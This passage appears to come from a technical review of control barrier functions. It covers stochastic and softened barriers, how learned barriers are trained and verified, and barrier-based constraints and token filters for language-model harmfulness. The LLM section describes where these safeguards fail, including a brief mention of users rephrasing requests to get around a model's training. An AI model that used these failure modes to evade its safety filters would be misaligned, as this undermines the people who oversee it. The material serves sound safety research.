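where α₃ is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. The first term grows without bound near the limit. With σ = 0.1, the vehicle has to retreat at a speed of about 1 when the margin is 0.01, and about 10 when it is 0.001. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes that controls must be unbounded at the boundary, which rules out the guarantee for real motors.

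Unbounded control isn't sufficient either. For constant noise of strength 1, So and colleagues show that a retreat speed of 1/√h still leaves a positive chance of reaching the limit, even though that speed also becomes infinite there. If the speed is c/h, the path never reaches the limit when c is at least 1/2. The condition derived from the barrier 1/h requires about twice that minimum. The same derivation with a logarithmic barrier, −log h, gives a leading term of σ²/(2h), which is exactly the minimum.

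For systems with limited control, we can only bound the probability of leaving the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) defines a zeroing barrier for this purpose. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a function for systems that move in steps. The function is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and doesn't rise on average at any step inside it. A path that starts where the function equals 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever leaving, because the average would rise above 0.1 if more paths left.

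Cao and colleagues point out that this bound can be uninformative. If each step adds normally distributed noise and the safe set is bounded, almost every path eventually leaves the set, so the guaranteed probability of staying in it forever is zero.

Bounds over a limited time are still possible if the function rises on average by at most c per step. The chance of leaving within N steps is then at most the function's starting value plus cN. Suppose a controller halves a vehicle's deviation e from its target at each step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is then added, and e must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The function 4e² equals 1 at the limits and rises by at most 0.01 per step on average. From e = 0, the chance of leaving within 10 steps is at most 10%. After 100 steps the bound reaches 100% and is useless, even though a crossing remains extremely unlikely because the limits are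 more than eight standard deviations from the target.

### Barriers softened on purpose

A slack variable turns a constraint into one that an optimizer can break at a cost. The programs that combine progress with safety put slack only on the progress requirement, but a designer who worries that the filter may have no solution can also put it on the safety condition. For the vehicle, the filter would then minimize

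(u − u₀)² + ρs² subject to u ≤ 2h + s,

where u₀ is the requested speed and s is the slack. This program always has a solution. But the vehicle now settles at h = −u₀/(2ρ). With ρ = 10, that is 0.05 past the line for a request of 1, and 0.5 past it for a request of 10. The slack has turned the filter into a quadratic penalty.

A cost of ps on the slack s ≥ 0 behaves like an absolute-value penalty. For a request of 1, the vehicle never crosses the line if p is at least 2. If p is 1, it drives across at a speed of 0.5 and doesn't stop. Slack also can't make up for weak actuators, so the car with limited brakes would still hit the wall.

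Designers soften logarithmic barriers in a similar way, by replacing the logarithm with another function below some small margin. Christian Feller and Christian Ebenbauer's relaxed logarithmic barrier, for model predictive control, switches to a quadratic that matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at that margin. The log-barrier extension of Hoel Kervadec and colleagues, for training neural networks, switches to a straight line. With a barrier weight of η = 1/t, the switch comes at a margin of 1/t². The barrier's slope there is t (η divided by the margin), and the line keeps that slope past the limit.

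Each unit of violation therefore adds t to the penalty, as it would under an absolute-value penalty of weight t. The optimizer settles inside the limit if the objective gains less than t per unit, but crosses it and keeps going if the objective gains more. The table shows where the optimizer settles under each version when maximizing kx subject to x ≤ 1, with η = 0.05. Both softened versions switch at a margin of 0.0025.

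| Objective slope k | Logarithmic barrier | Quadratic continuation | Linear continuation, t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | no resting point |
| 100 | 0.0005 | −0.0075 | no resting point |

The three versions are indistinguishable when the objective is weak, so a test at k = 10 would not reveal what happens at k = 30. The quadratic version always has a resting point, but its margin is zero or negative when k is 40 or more.

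Usmanova and colleagues set a minimum value for noisy margins, which also limits how strongly the barrier can push the optimizer away from the constraint boundary. An optimizer without LB-SGD's step limits could therefore cross the boundary in the same way.

People accept this weakness because a softened barrier can start from infeasible points. At x = 3 in the one-variable problem with k = 1, the linear continuation gives a combined slope of −19, which points back toward the feasible set, whereas the plain logarithm is undefined there. With a softened barrier, IPO could have started from an untrained policy that broke the limit.

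A softened barrier can also bring the optimizer back if noise or a long step carries it across the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that every iterate is feasible. Raising t during the run eventually pushes the penalty per unit of violation above any finite multiplier, so in a convex problem the final iterate can still be feasible even if earlier ones weren't.

### Bounded excess and lost guarantees

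The excess stays bounded only if the correction past the limit can grow to match the error. In the wind example it can, because the commanded reverse speed grows with the violation. Squared slack and the quadratic continuation also keep the excess bounded, as long as the request or the objective's slope has a known maximum. The designer can then tighten the limit by the largest excess.

Allowances set separately for each error may not be enough when the errors combine. Wind alone carried the vehicle 0.05 past the line, and a hold of T = 0.6 alone carried it 0.1 past. With both, a single update takes it from a margin of 0.5 to −0.16, so tightening the limit by 0.15, the sum of the two overshoots, would not quite be enough.

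Tightening can't restore the guarantee if the error can exceed the largest possible correction. The linear continuation's correction never exceeds t, and a vehicle without reverse can't make a backward correction at all. In Kolathaya and Ames's unrepaired example, the disturbance outgrows the correction as the state moves away from the limit.

With normally distributed noise, extra margin makes a crossing rarer but never impossible. If the errors at successive updates are independent, a margin of three standard deviations fails about once in 740 updates, and a margin of five about once in 3.5 million. A filter that runs 100 times per second makes 3.5 million updates in about ten hours.

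## Barriers learned from data, and how they are checked

The barrier functions in the last two sections came from formulas, such as the gap minus the stopping distance for one car and one wall. Nobody has such a formula for a robot arm with several joints moving among obstacles. An older technique, sum-of-squares programming, searches for polynomial barriers, but it generally needs polynomial equations of motion, and the designer has to guess which polynomial terms to include. Many researchers now train a neural CBF instead, a neural network that takes the state as input and returns h. Checking that h satisfies the CBF conditions at every state is a separate and usually harder step.

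### Training a neural CBF

The designer samples many states, labels each as safe or unsafe, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss. Three terms make up the loss, where δ is a small buffer:

- A safe state should have h of at least δ, so it adds max(0, δ − h).
- An unsafe state should have h of at most −δ, so it adds max(0, h + δ).
- At a safe state, some permitted control should keep dh/dt at or above −α(h), so the state adds any shortfall that remains under the best control.

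With δ = 0.05, a safe state with h = 0.03 adds 0.02 to the loss, and an unsafe state with h = 0.01 adds 0.06. If h may fall at a rate of at most 0.2 but falls at 0.3 even under the best control, the state adds 0.1. This last term requires a model of the dynamics, because dh/dt is the network's gradient multiplied by the rate at which the state changes.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues use smooth versions of these terms and train the network in two phases. They first train it to separate safe from unsafe states, then gradually raise the weight of the decrease term. They also penalize the unsafe samples with the highest h more strongly than the rest.

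The terms can conflict. A designer who labels states by position alone will label a car safe even when it is too close to a wall to stop. The first term then pushes h up at a state where no valid CBF can be positive. The decrease condition also matters only where h is non-negative, and that region changes during training. Shakhesi and colleagues handle both problems by applying the condition only where h is above a slightly negative value, and by requiring a positive h only at chosen starting states or over a minimum area. States outside the region add to the loss if they could satisfy the condition, which encourages the region to grow.

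### Zero loss and a crossed limit

Take the vehicle that controls its own speed and must stay at or below x = 1. Suppose the training set contains the safe states 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 and the unsafe states 1.1, 1.2, …, 2.0, and training produces

h(x) = 1.02 − x.

With δ = 0.05, the loss is zero because the nearest safe sample has h = 0.12, the nearest unsafe sample has h = −0.08, and the vehicle can always satisfy the decrease condition by standing still. But h is also positive between 1 and 1.02, where the vehicle is unsafe. A filter with a gain of 2 therefore slows the vehicle as it approaches 1.02 instead of 1. If the requested speed is 1, the vehicle crosses the limit about 1.6 time units after the filter first acts.

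More samples would reveal the error but might barely raise the average loss. If the designer draws unsafe states at random between 1 and 2 and sets δ to zero, 2% of them fall in the misjudged interval, and the average loss is 0.0002. Training reduces the average loss, but safety depends on the worst state, because if every permitted control moves the state outward at a single point on the boundary, a trajectory can leave there, however well h behaves elsewhere.

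Random testing can also miss violations. If they fill 0.01% of a region, 5,000 independent, uniformly drawn samples will miss all of them 61% of the time.

### Wrong signs, wrong slopes and missing data

The fitted h above has the wrong sign on part of the unsafe set, so it classifies some unsafe states as safe. The opposite mistake usually only shrinks the region the system can use. If the designer knows that h is never too high by more than 0.02, subtracting 0.02 corrects the sign on those unsafe states. Knowing only the typical error isn't enough, particularly since a policy that searches for high values of h tends to find states where h is too high.

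A filter also uses the slope of h, which can be badly wrong even when the value is nearly right. Adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(200x) to a barrier changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 2. In the earlier example, a robot in a plane was 0.25 from a limit on its first coordinate and requested a velocity of (1, 1), which the filter changed to (0.5, 1). The true gradient of h was (−1, 0). If a learned h has the correct value of 0.25 but a gradient of (−0.6, 0.8), the filter calculates that the margin is growing at a rate of 0.2. It passes the request unchanged, so the robot approaches the limit at twice the permitted speed.

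A barrier with the wrong slope outside the safe set can reverse the filter's correction. The function h(x) = (1 − x)(2 − x) has the correct sign at every state from 0 up to 2, so a sign check on labelled states in that range would find nothing wrong. Suppose a gust pushes the vehicle to x = 1.6, where h is −0.24 and its slope is 0.2. With a gain of 2, the filter has to make h rise at a rate of at least 0.48, so it commands a speed of at least 2.4 away from the safe set.

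Both errors are most likely where the training set has few states, and a filter can drive the system into those states. For example, data from a driver who brakes early will include few states in which the car is moving slowly a centimetre from a wall, but a filtered vehicle spends most of its time there if its controller keeps requesting forward motion.

Fernando Castañeda and colleagues' in-distribution barrier functions (2023) provide a filter that keeps the system near states resembling safe demonstrations, so it doesn't need examples of failure. The method generates negative examples by choosing actions that the demonstrator would probably not take and using a learned model to predict where those actions lead. It works on camera images, which a network first compresses into a shorter list of numbers, and the researchers tested it on two simulated tasks. The filter excludes safe states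 that the demonstrator never visited, and it still depends on a learned judgement of what counts as familiar.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, accept that a learned barrier will be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. They study policies that adapt to a new task from their recent history without changing their weights. The barrier value, or margin, is the remaining cost budget minus an action's predicted future cost, for which they take the highest prediction from several networks. They prove that the best margin available at the next step is at least the current action's margin minus two errors. The first is the amount by which the predicted cost falls short of the next cost plus the cost predicted after it. The second comes from mispredicting the next state. If the margin is 2 and these errors total 0.75 per step,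 the bound guarantees a positive margin for only two steps, even if the policy then always chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost.

Kwon and colleagues therefore use the barrier to make risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 1 keeps 37% of its weight, and one predicted to exceed it by 3 keeps 5%. After a short period of adaptation, their method earned higher reward than an existing safe method in four of five benchmarks, with equal or lower average cost in all five. However, the policy can still choose an action predicted to exceed the budget.

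### Demonstrations without failures

In 2020, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed learning a CBF from an expert's safe trajectories, for systems whose equations of motion are known. The method uses the expert's action as the control in the decrease condition at each recorded state. But safe trajectories contain no unsafe examples. Without those, the constant function h = 1 gives zero loss, even though a filter that uses it never intervenes.

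Robey and colleagues supply the missing unsafe examples by labeling a thin layer around the demonstrated region as unsafe. If the recorded positions run from 0 to 0.8, samples between 0.8 and 0.9 are labeled unsafe, which forces h to cross zero near 0.8. The filter then keeps the vehicle out of the stretch between 0.8 and 1, even though that stretch is safe. To make that space usable, the expert would have to drive closer to the wall during the demonstrations.

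Their guarantee combines dense samples with bounds on how quickly h and the decrease condition can change. If the slope of h is at most L in size, and every state in the unsafe layer is within a distance r of a sample, then h is negative throughout the layer whenever it is below −Lr at the samples. This rule also reveals the error in h(x) = 1.02 − x, whose slope has size 1. The unsafe states just beyond the limit are up to 0.1 from the nearest unsafe sample, so h would have to be below −0.1 at that sample, but it is −0.08 there.

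With this rule, a finite number of samples is enough for a proof, but the number needed grows quickly with the dimension. A grid with ten points per variable has a million points in six dimensions and a trillion in twelve.

### Proving the conditions over a region

A verifier has to prove that, throughout the region of interest, every unsafe state has a negative h and every safe state with a nonnegative h has a permitted control that satisfies the decrease condition. A safe state with a negative h doesn't need such a control, because it is left out of the certified set.

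Designers can check these statements with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. They use it to search for a state that violates a condition. If the solver proves that none exists, h is valid. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that such solvers scale poorly, partly because they make little use of parallel computation on graphics processors. The verifier in their tutorial instead computes guaranteed bounds over a box of states, and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

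As a small example, suppose a network computes

h(x) = 0.9 − x + ReLU(x − 1.5),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier must prove that h is negative for every x from 1 to 2.

1. It could bound each part separately. The largest value of 0.9 − x is −0.1 and the largest value of the ReLU is 0.5, so h is at most 0.4. This proves nothing, because the two maxima occur at opposite ends of the interval.
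2. A linear bound keeps track of x. Over this interval, the ReLU never exceeds the line 0.5(x − 1), so h is at most 0.4 − 0.5x. That is −0.1 at x = 1 and lower everywhere else, which completes the proof.
3. If even the linear bound had been inconclusive, the verifier would have split the interval and bounded each half separately.

In a larger network, the verifier passes linear bounds from layer to layer. The bounds loosen with each layer but tighten as the regions shrink.

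The decrease condition is harder to check because it multiplies the gradient of the network by the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues extend the bounds to the gradient and replace each product with a linear expression. For example, if a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 3 and 4, then (a − 1)(b − 3) can't be negative, so ab is at least 3a + b − 3. They also replace the dynamics with a straight-line approximation and a guaranteed bound on its error. The condition then becomes a linear inequality, which the verifier can check at the corners of a region. The regions are triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones. If the verifier can neither prove the conditions in a region nor find a violation, it splits the region along its longest edge.

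Vertovec and colleagues tested their method on six systems with two to four state variables. They used a graphics card with 6 GB of memory and compared the method with dReal, an SMT solver. Each row of the table covers a different system.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
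| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

The verifier certified 100% of the region in all six cases. Where dReal also finished, the new method was more than 300 times as fast. But the last system took almost 1,300 times as long to verify as the first with a network of the same size, so the number of neurons is a poor predictor of verification time. The verifier had to split the region most finely where h or the slack in the decrease condition was close to zero, so a barrier that leaves little slack takes longer to check. The 100% result also covers only networks selected for the paper after tuning the training settings, so it doesn't show how often training produces a valid barrier.

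### Exact checks for ReLU networks

Bounds can fail to confirm that h is valid even when it is. ReLU networks allow an exact check because they are piecewise linear. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons defines a region with flat sides where h is a linear function of the state.

The kinks between regions are harder to check because h has no single gradient there. For h = 1 − max(x₁, x₂), the gradient jumps from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) at the corner (1, 1). *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking each region's own gradient along its part of the boundary, including the kinks, is enough to show that the set is invariant. In this example, x₁ must not be increasing anywhere on the right edge of the set and x₂ must not be increasing anywhere on the top edge, so both conditions apply at the corner. The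 checks are also necessary, so if any of them fails, the set is not invariant.

An exact method that Hongchao Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 also had to examine combinations of regions that meet. If ten regions meet at a point, they form up to 1,023 combinations, whereas Ren and colleagues check at most ten regions there. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Pick one state with a positive h and one with a negative h, and repeatedly halve the line between them to find a region that the boundary crosses.
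2. Move into neighbouring regions through the sides that the boundary also crosses, until no new regions turn up. This covers the whole boundary if it is in one piece.
3. In each region, look for a boundary state that moves outward.

They tested 24 certificates on four systems with two to six variables and verified or refuted every one. These systems had no control input, so the tests covered only whether a fixed system stays in its set. The 2023 method verified five of the seven certificates for the two-variable system, but it returned no verdict or ran out of memory on the larger systems. The new method was faster in all but one of the cases where both finished.

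Run time still rose steeply. On the six-variable system, checking a network with two layers of 12 neurons took about 90 times as long as checking one with two layers of 8, and about 8,000 times as long as checking a 32-neuron network on the two-variable system.

### Retraining on counterexamples

When a verifier finds a violation, the designer can use it as training data. Shakhesi and colleagues repeat the following loop:

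1. Train h until the loss is zero on all the samples.
2. Search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. Add any such state to the samples and retrain, starting from the previous weights.
4. Stop when the search proves that no violation remains, or when time runs out.

For the fitted barrier 1.02 − x, the search might return x = 1.01. With that state added to the unsafe samples, zero loss requires h(1.01) to be at most −0.05. If h keeps the form c − x, c must be at most 0.96, and the safe sample at 0.9 requires c to be at least 0.95. Any c in this range gives a valid barrier, so the loop ends after one correction. The barrier keeps the vehicle out of 0.04 to 0.05 of usable space.

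Their verifier finds the controls itself instead of relying on a trained policy. It finds a control that works at the centre of a box, then tests whether the same control works throughout the box, and splits the box if it doesn't. Below a minimum box size, it stops splitting and reports a possible violation. It can therefore reject a valid barrier, but it never accepts an invalid one.

The loop took about 8 minutes for a system with two variables and 12 minutes for a cart balancing a pole, which has four. Shakhesi and colleagues used quadratic polynomials for these barriers instead of neural networks so that the filter could solve its optimization quickly at each step. The cart-pole barrier uses only two of the system's four variables, because the limit applies only to the pole's angle and angular speed, and neither depends on the cart's position or speed in the equations. Shakhesi and colleagues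 report that verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

All these systems are very small compared with most robots. A robot with 20 joints has 40 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Halving the range of every variable would create about a trillion boxes, while the hardest case in Vertovec and colleagues' tests needed three million regions. Splitting only where necessary reduces the number, but none of these results suggests that it would do so enough. Verifying a policy that acts on camera images would also require a model of how each state of the world appears in an image.

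### Language models that propose barriers

A solver's proof doesn't depend on where the candidate formula came from, so a language model can propose one. *BarrierBench* (2025), by Taheri, Taban and colleagues, tests this on 100 systems with one to eight variables. The model must find a barrier certificate that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and for 68 of the systems it must also propose a controller.

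In one example with two variables, x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.46 among the starting states and at least 0.56 among the unsafe ones. The model produced x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, which is zero on a circle between the two sets. Each step of the system moves the state closer to the origin, so no trajectory can cross the circle outward.

For each problem, the framework looks up a similar problem that has already been solved, prompts the language model for a certificate and tests it on 5,000 sampled states. It rejects the candidate if any state violates a condition. Candidates that pass go to an SMT solver, and the model receives any violated conditions and counterexamples for its next attempt. The model may try five different structures and refine each up to four times.

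| Language model | Single prompt | Full framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 problems, 49 of them on the first attempt. Taheri and colleagues attribute this to the solved examples, because the single prompt, which had no examples, solved 41. A difference of eight problems is modest evidence, and they didn't run the framework without the examples. The framework also stores each new solution, so solutions to earlier benchmark problems can help with later ones. The feedback loop's contribution is clearer, since the other 41 successes came after at least one failed attempt. Both models are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

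The ten unsolved problems had highly nonlinear dynamics, including combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. For some, the model found no suitable certificate, and for others the solver timed out. A better language model would help only with the first group.

Some of the solved problems are easier than their dimension suggests. In one example with four variables, each variable has its own control with no limit on its strength. The system starts within 0.3 of the origin and only has to stay within 2.5 of it. This example leaves out actuator limits, which caused much of the difficulty in designing CBFs by hand.

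When the solver used for verification can't handle a term such as a sine, the framework may replace it with a Taylor approximation, a polynomial that matches the term near one point. The solver then certifies a slightly different system from the one in the benchmark, unless the proof bounds the approximation error, as in Vertovec and colleagues' method.

### What the proof takes for granted

A verified certificate holds only for the equations given to the verifier. The function h = 1 − x passes every check for the modelled vehicle, but the unmodelled wind in the last section carried that vehicle past the limit. A proof can allow for a disturbance if its maximum size is known. If the equations come from a network fitted to data, the proof applies to that network, and the network's errors need a separate bound.

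The proof also covers only the region the verifier searched. If the set where h is non-negative touches the edge of that region, a trajectory may leave there without violating any condition the verifier checked.

The unsafe set is also an input. If a map places the wall at 1.2 instead of 1, then h = 1.2 − x is a valid barrier for the map, and the filter will let the vehicle hit the real wall. In the cart-pole example, the certificate keeps the pole upright but allows the cart to run off the end of its track, because the limits don't include the cart's position. More training or a faster verifier can't reveal such an omission.

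An engineer can write the unsafe set for a wall or a joint angle as an inequality and compare it with the real machine. Camera images and the hidden states of a language model usually have no such inequality, and the designer has only labelled examples. A verifier can check the barrier against those labels but can't determine whether the states between them are safe.

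## Barriers applied to language models

No inequality defines harmful text, so a barrier for a language model has to act on a harm score, which comes from human judgments or a network trained to predict them. Developers already train on such scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model is trained to earn more reward. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. A reward model is trained on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. The language model is then trained to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

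This is a constrained Markov decision process. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Safe RLHF enforces the limit with an adjustable multiplier, so it can overshoot the limit, as other primal-dual methods can.

### A logarithmic barrier trained on yes-or-no answers

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. Its method, ZO-LBPG, extends LB-SGD to a learner that receives only binary answers, never a reward or a cost. Evaluators choose which of two responses is more helpful, choose which is more harmless, or say whether a single response is harmless enough.

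The learner infers the margin from evaluators' answers about single responses. Chen and colleagues assume that an evaluator approves a response with margin x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If 40 of 64 evaluators approve, a frequency of 0.625, the estimated margin is log(0.625/0.375), or 0.51. The policy's margin is the average over responses to many prompts. Taking the logarithm biases each estimate slightly. With 64 evaluators and a true margin of 1, the estimate is about 0.02 too high on average. Averaging over more responses doesn't remove this bias, but asking more evaluators about each response reduces it.

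The learner estimates the gradients from comparisons:

1. Shift the policy's parameters a distance μ in a random direction.
2. Generate one response with the current policy and one with the shifted policy, using the same prompt and the same random numbers.
3. Ask evaluators which response is more helpful and which is more harmless, and convert the frequencies into score differences.
4. Multiply each difference by the direction and by d/μ, where d is the number of parameters, and average over many directions.

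The shared random numbers keep the two responses identical until the policies choose different tokens, which removes much of the noise from the comparison.

Margins must be estimated more accurately than gradients. The barrier multiplies an error in a constraint's gradient by η/margin, but a small error in the margin by about η/margin², as in LB-SGD. With a gradient of 1 and a margin of 0.01, the margin estimate must therefore be about 100 times as accurate as the gradient estimate.

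Evaluators also read responses from the shifted policies, so those policies have to be feasible too. ZO-LBPG therefore caps the shift size μ according to the margin. If the lower confidence bound on the margin is 0.10 and the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, a shift of up to 0.2 can't cross the limit. The updates follow LB-SGD's half-margin rule. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs is feasible, including the shifted ones.

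The method needs on the order of ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human answers to come within about ε of the best reward. Chen and colleagues emphasize that the first term doesn't depend on d, the number of parameters. But if we ignore constants, the second term is larger unless ε is below 1/d⁵, which is about 0.00003 for just eight parameters.

### What stayed positive

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that learns from the same kinds of answers. They ran each method for 2,000 iterations with ten random seeds on a synthetic task with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints. In the language-model task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 300 iterations with three seeds. They froze the original model and trained only eight added parameters, which shift its internal activations in directions associated with safety and helpfulness.

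| Task | Infeasible iterates, ZO-LBPG | Infeasible iterates, ZPGPD-HF | Worst margin, ZO-LBPG | Worst margin, ZPGPD-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 64 evaluators | 0% | 66.6% | 0.081 | −0.118 |
| Synthetic, 8 evaluators | 0% | 68.9% | 0.127 | −0.179 |
| Language model, 256 evaluators | 0% | 43.5% | 0.025 | −0.512 |

On the synthetic task, ZO-LBPG's shifted policies also stayed feasible, with a worst margin of 0.048, but this caution limited their improvement. The starting policy scored 3.87, and the best feasible policy scores 5.31. ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of that gap with 64 evaluators and 35% with 8, while ZPGPD-HF closed about 94% and 87%. Over the second half of training, ZPGPD-HF's average margin was close to zero, so it met the limits on average but broke them on most iterations.

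For the language model, ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. ZPGPD-HF reached 2.94, or 2.86 counting only its feasible iterates. An unconstrained run reached 3.52 with a margin of about −0.9.

ZO-LBPG's margin fell from 0.89 to about 0.17 during training, so by this measure the model became less harmless as it became more helpful. The policy stopped short of the limit largely because ZO-LBPG divides by the lower confidence bound on the margin instead of the estimate. If the bound is w below the estimate, the policy settles at a margin of about w + η/λ, as if the designer had tightened the limit by w. Here w was about 0.14. Better measurements would reduce w and let the policy settle closer to the limit.

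The zero in the table's last row is uncertain because each margin had a standard error of about 0.05, so the true margin behind the lowest estimate, 0.025, could be slightly negative. ZPGPD-HF's violations were clearer, with margins more than two standard errors below zero for 31.3% of its iterates.

No people took part in either experiment. For the language model, Chen and colleagues simulated the evaluators with the Beaver-7B reward and cost models, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. They also measured the margins with the cost model, so the margins that stayed positive were those on Beaver's score. A human trial would have been impractical because each run used about 157 million answers. Each iteration used 1,024 responses and 512 pairs, with 256 answers per question.

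The limit also applies to an average. Harmlessness was scored from 0 to 5, and the average score had to be at least 2.25. A policy that gave the worst possible response to half the prompts and the best possible response to the other half would average 2.5. Its margin of 0.25 would be larger than that of ZO-LBPG's final policy.

### A tightened limit and a final test

For many developers, an infeasible policy during training does no harm as long as nobody uses it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, accept such policies and control only which model the training procedure returns. Their method, HC-RLHF, combines constraint tightening with rejection:

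1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model with primal-dual updates, requiring the average cost plus K standard deviations to stay at or below a limit τ.
3. Generate responses to the test prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The tightening in step 2 is much larger than the allowance in step 3. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5, each training batch has 64 prompts, the test set has 4,000, and the accepted error rate δ is 10%. The confidence bound in step 3 is then only 0.10 above the measured average. In step 2, Chittepu and colleagues set K to four times the corresponding allowance for a training batch plus twice the allowance for the test set, which tightens the limit by about 3.4. They make it this strict to offset the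 selection effect, since training compares many versions of the model on the same data.

HC-RLHF provably returns a model with a true average cost above τ with probability at most δ. Such a model can pass the test only if the confidence bound falls below its true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee holds regardless of how training went, because the test prompts weren't used in training. It assumes that the average cost on the test prompts is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts, and that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. People who rephrase their requests to get around the model's training violate the second assumption.

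The theorem also doesn't guarantee that 90% of returned models are feasible. If training always produces models slightly above the limit, up to 10% of them can pass, and all of those are infeasible. The selection effect returns if a team keeps testing new candidates until one passes. In ten independent tests of infeasible models, the chance that at least one passes can reach 65%.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. Their cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe for each model. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time for Llama and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B.

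Thirty trials on the smallest model tested the guarantee, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts. HC-RLHF returned no infeasible model. If its true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate was lower. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject a bad model. On Llama, with one run per method at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met every limit and Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, −9 and −12.

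Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, and the training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged but could put a feasible model over the cost limit. The comparisons therefore can't determine which cost separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF includes extra loss terms that push harmful responses' costs up and harmless responses' costs down. HC-RLHF leaves these out, so its guarantee controls the average cost relative to a zero point that the human judgments don't fix.

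### Filtering tokens

A safety filter can instead correct a trained model's output as it is generated. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied a CBF filter to Llama 3's output and used RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to score the text. In a later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), they stress that the filter is an add-on, so the original model needs no further training.

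A filter of this kind removes tokens that would reduce the margin too quickly. Suppose the text so far has a margin of 0.4 and the filter uses the discrete-time condition from earlier with γ = 0.5, so the next margin must be at least 0.2. If three candidate tokens lead to margins of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the filter removes the third, even though the text would still be within the limit. Plain rejection would allow that token, and every good continuation might then cross the limit. Miyaoka and Inoue report that their filter reduced the number of interventions.

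Text suits the CBF condition in that the filter can compute the next state exactly. The model only appends a token to the text, and no disturbance acts on it like the wind that pushed the vehicle past its limit. But nothing ensures that some sensible token always satisfies the condition. The score also has to be meaningful for unfinished sentences, because a classifier may rate "To kill the" as threatening before the model can add "process, press Ctrl-C".

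*RBCBF* (2026) deals with prompts that keep leading a model back to unsafe text. It combines barrier control with rollback, so the model can return to an earlier point in its response when correcting the latest token isn't enough.

### Steering through the first token

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025) presents a theoretical version in which the filter changes only the first token's internal representation. It treats the model's layers as moments in continuous time, and the change spreads to the last token as the layers process the text. In this setting, almost any function that meets mild conditions is a control barrier function (CBF). According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), this result holds for almost every choice of the model's weights.

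Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that the exceptional weights can differ from one state to another, so anyone applying the result to a particular model has to check the condition over the whole region where that model operates. The theory also assumes a smooth toxicity score and unlimited control, and leaves out the discrete layers and random token sampling of real language models.

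Singh and colleagues also object that a CBF filter lets the text stay arbitrarily close to the toxicity limit, which is the boundary-hugging of the filtered vehicle. They replace the CBF condition with one based on

log(h/(h − ε)),

where h is the margin and ε is a required clearance. This function becomes infinite when h falls to ε, so the barrier acts before the text reaches the limit.

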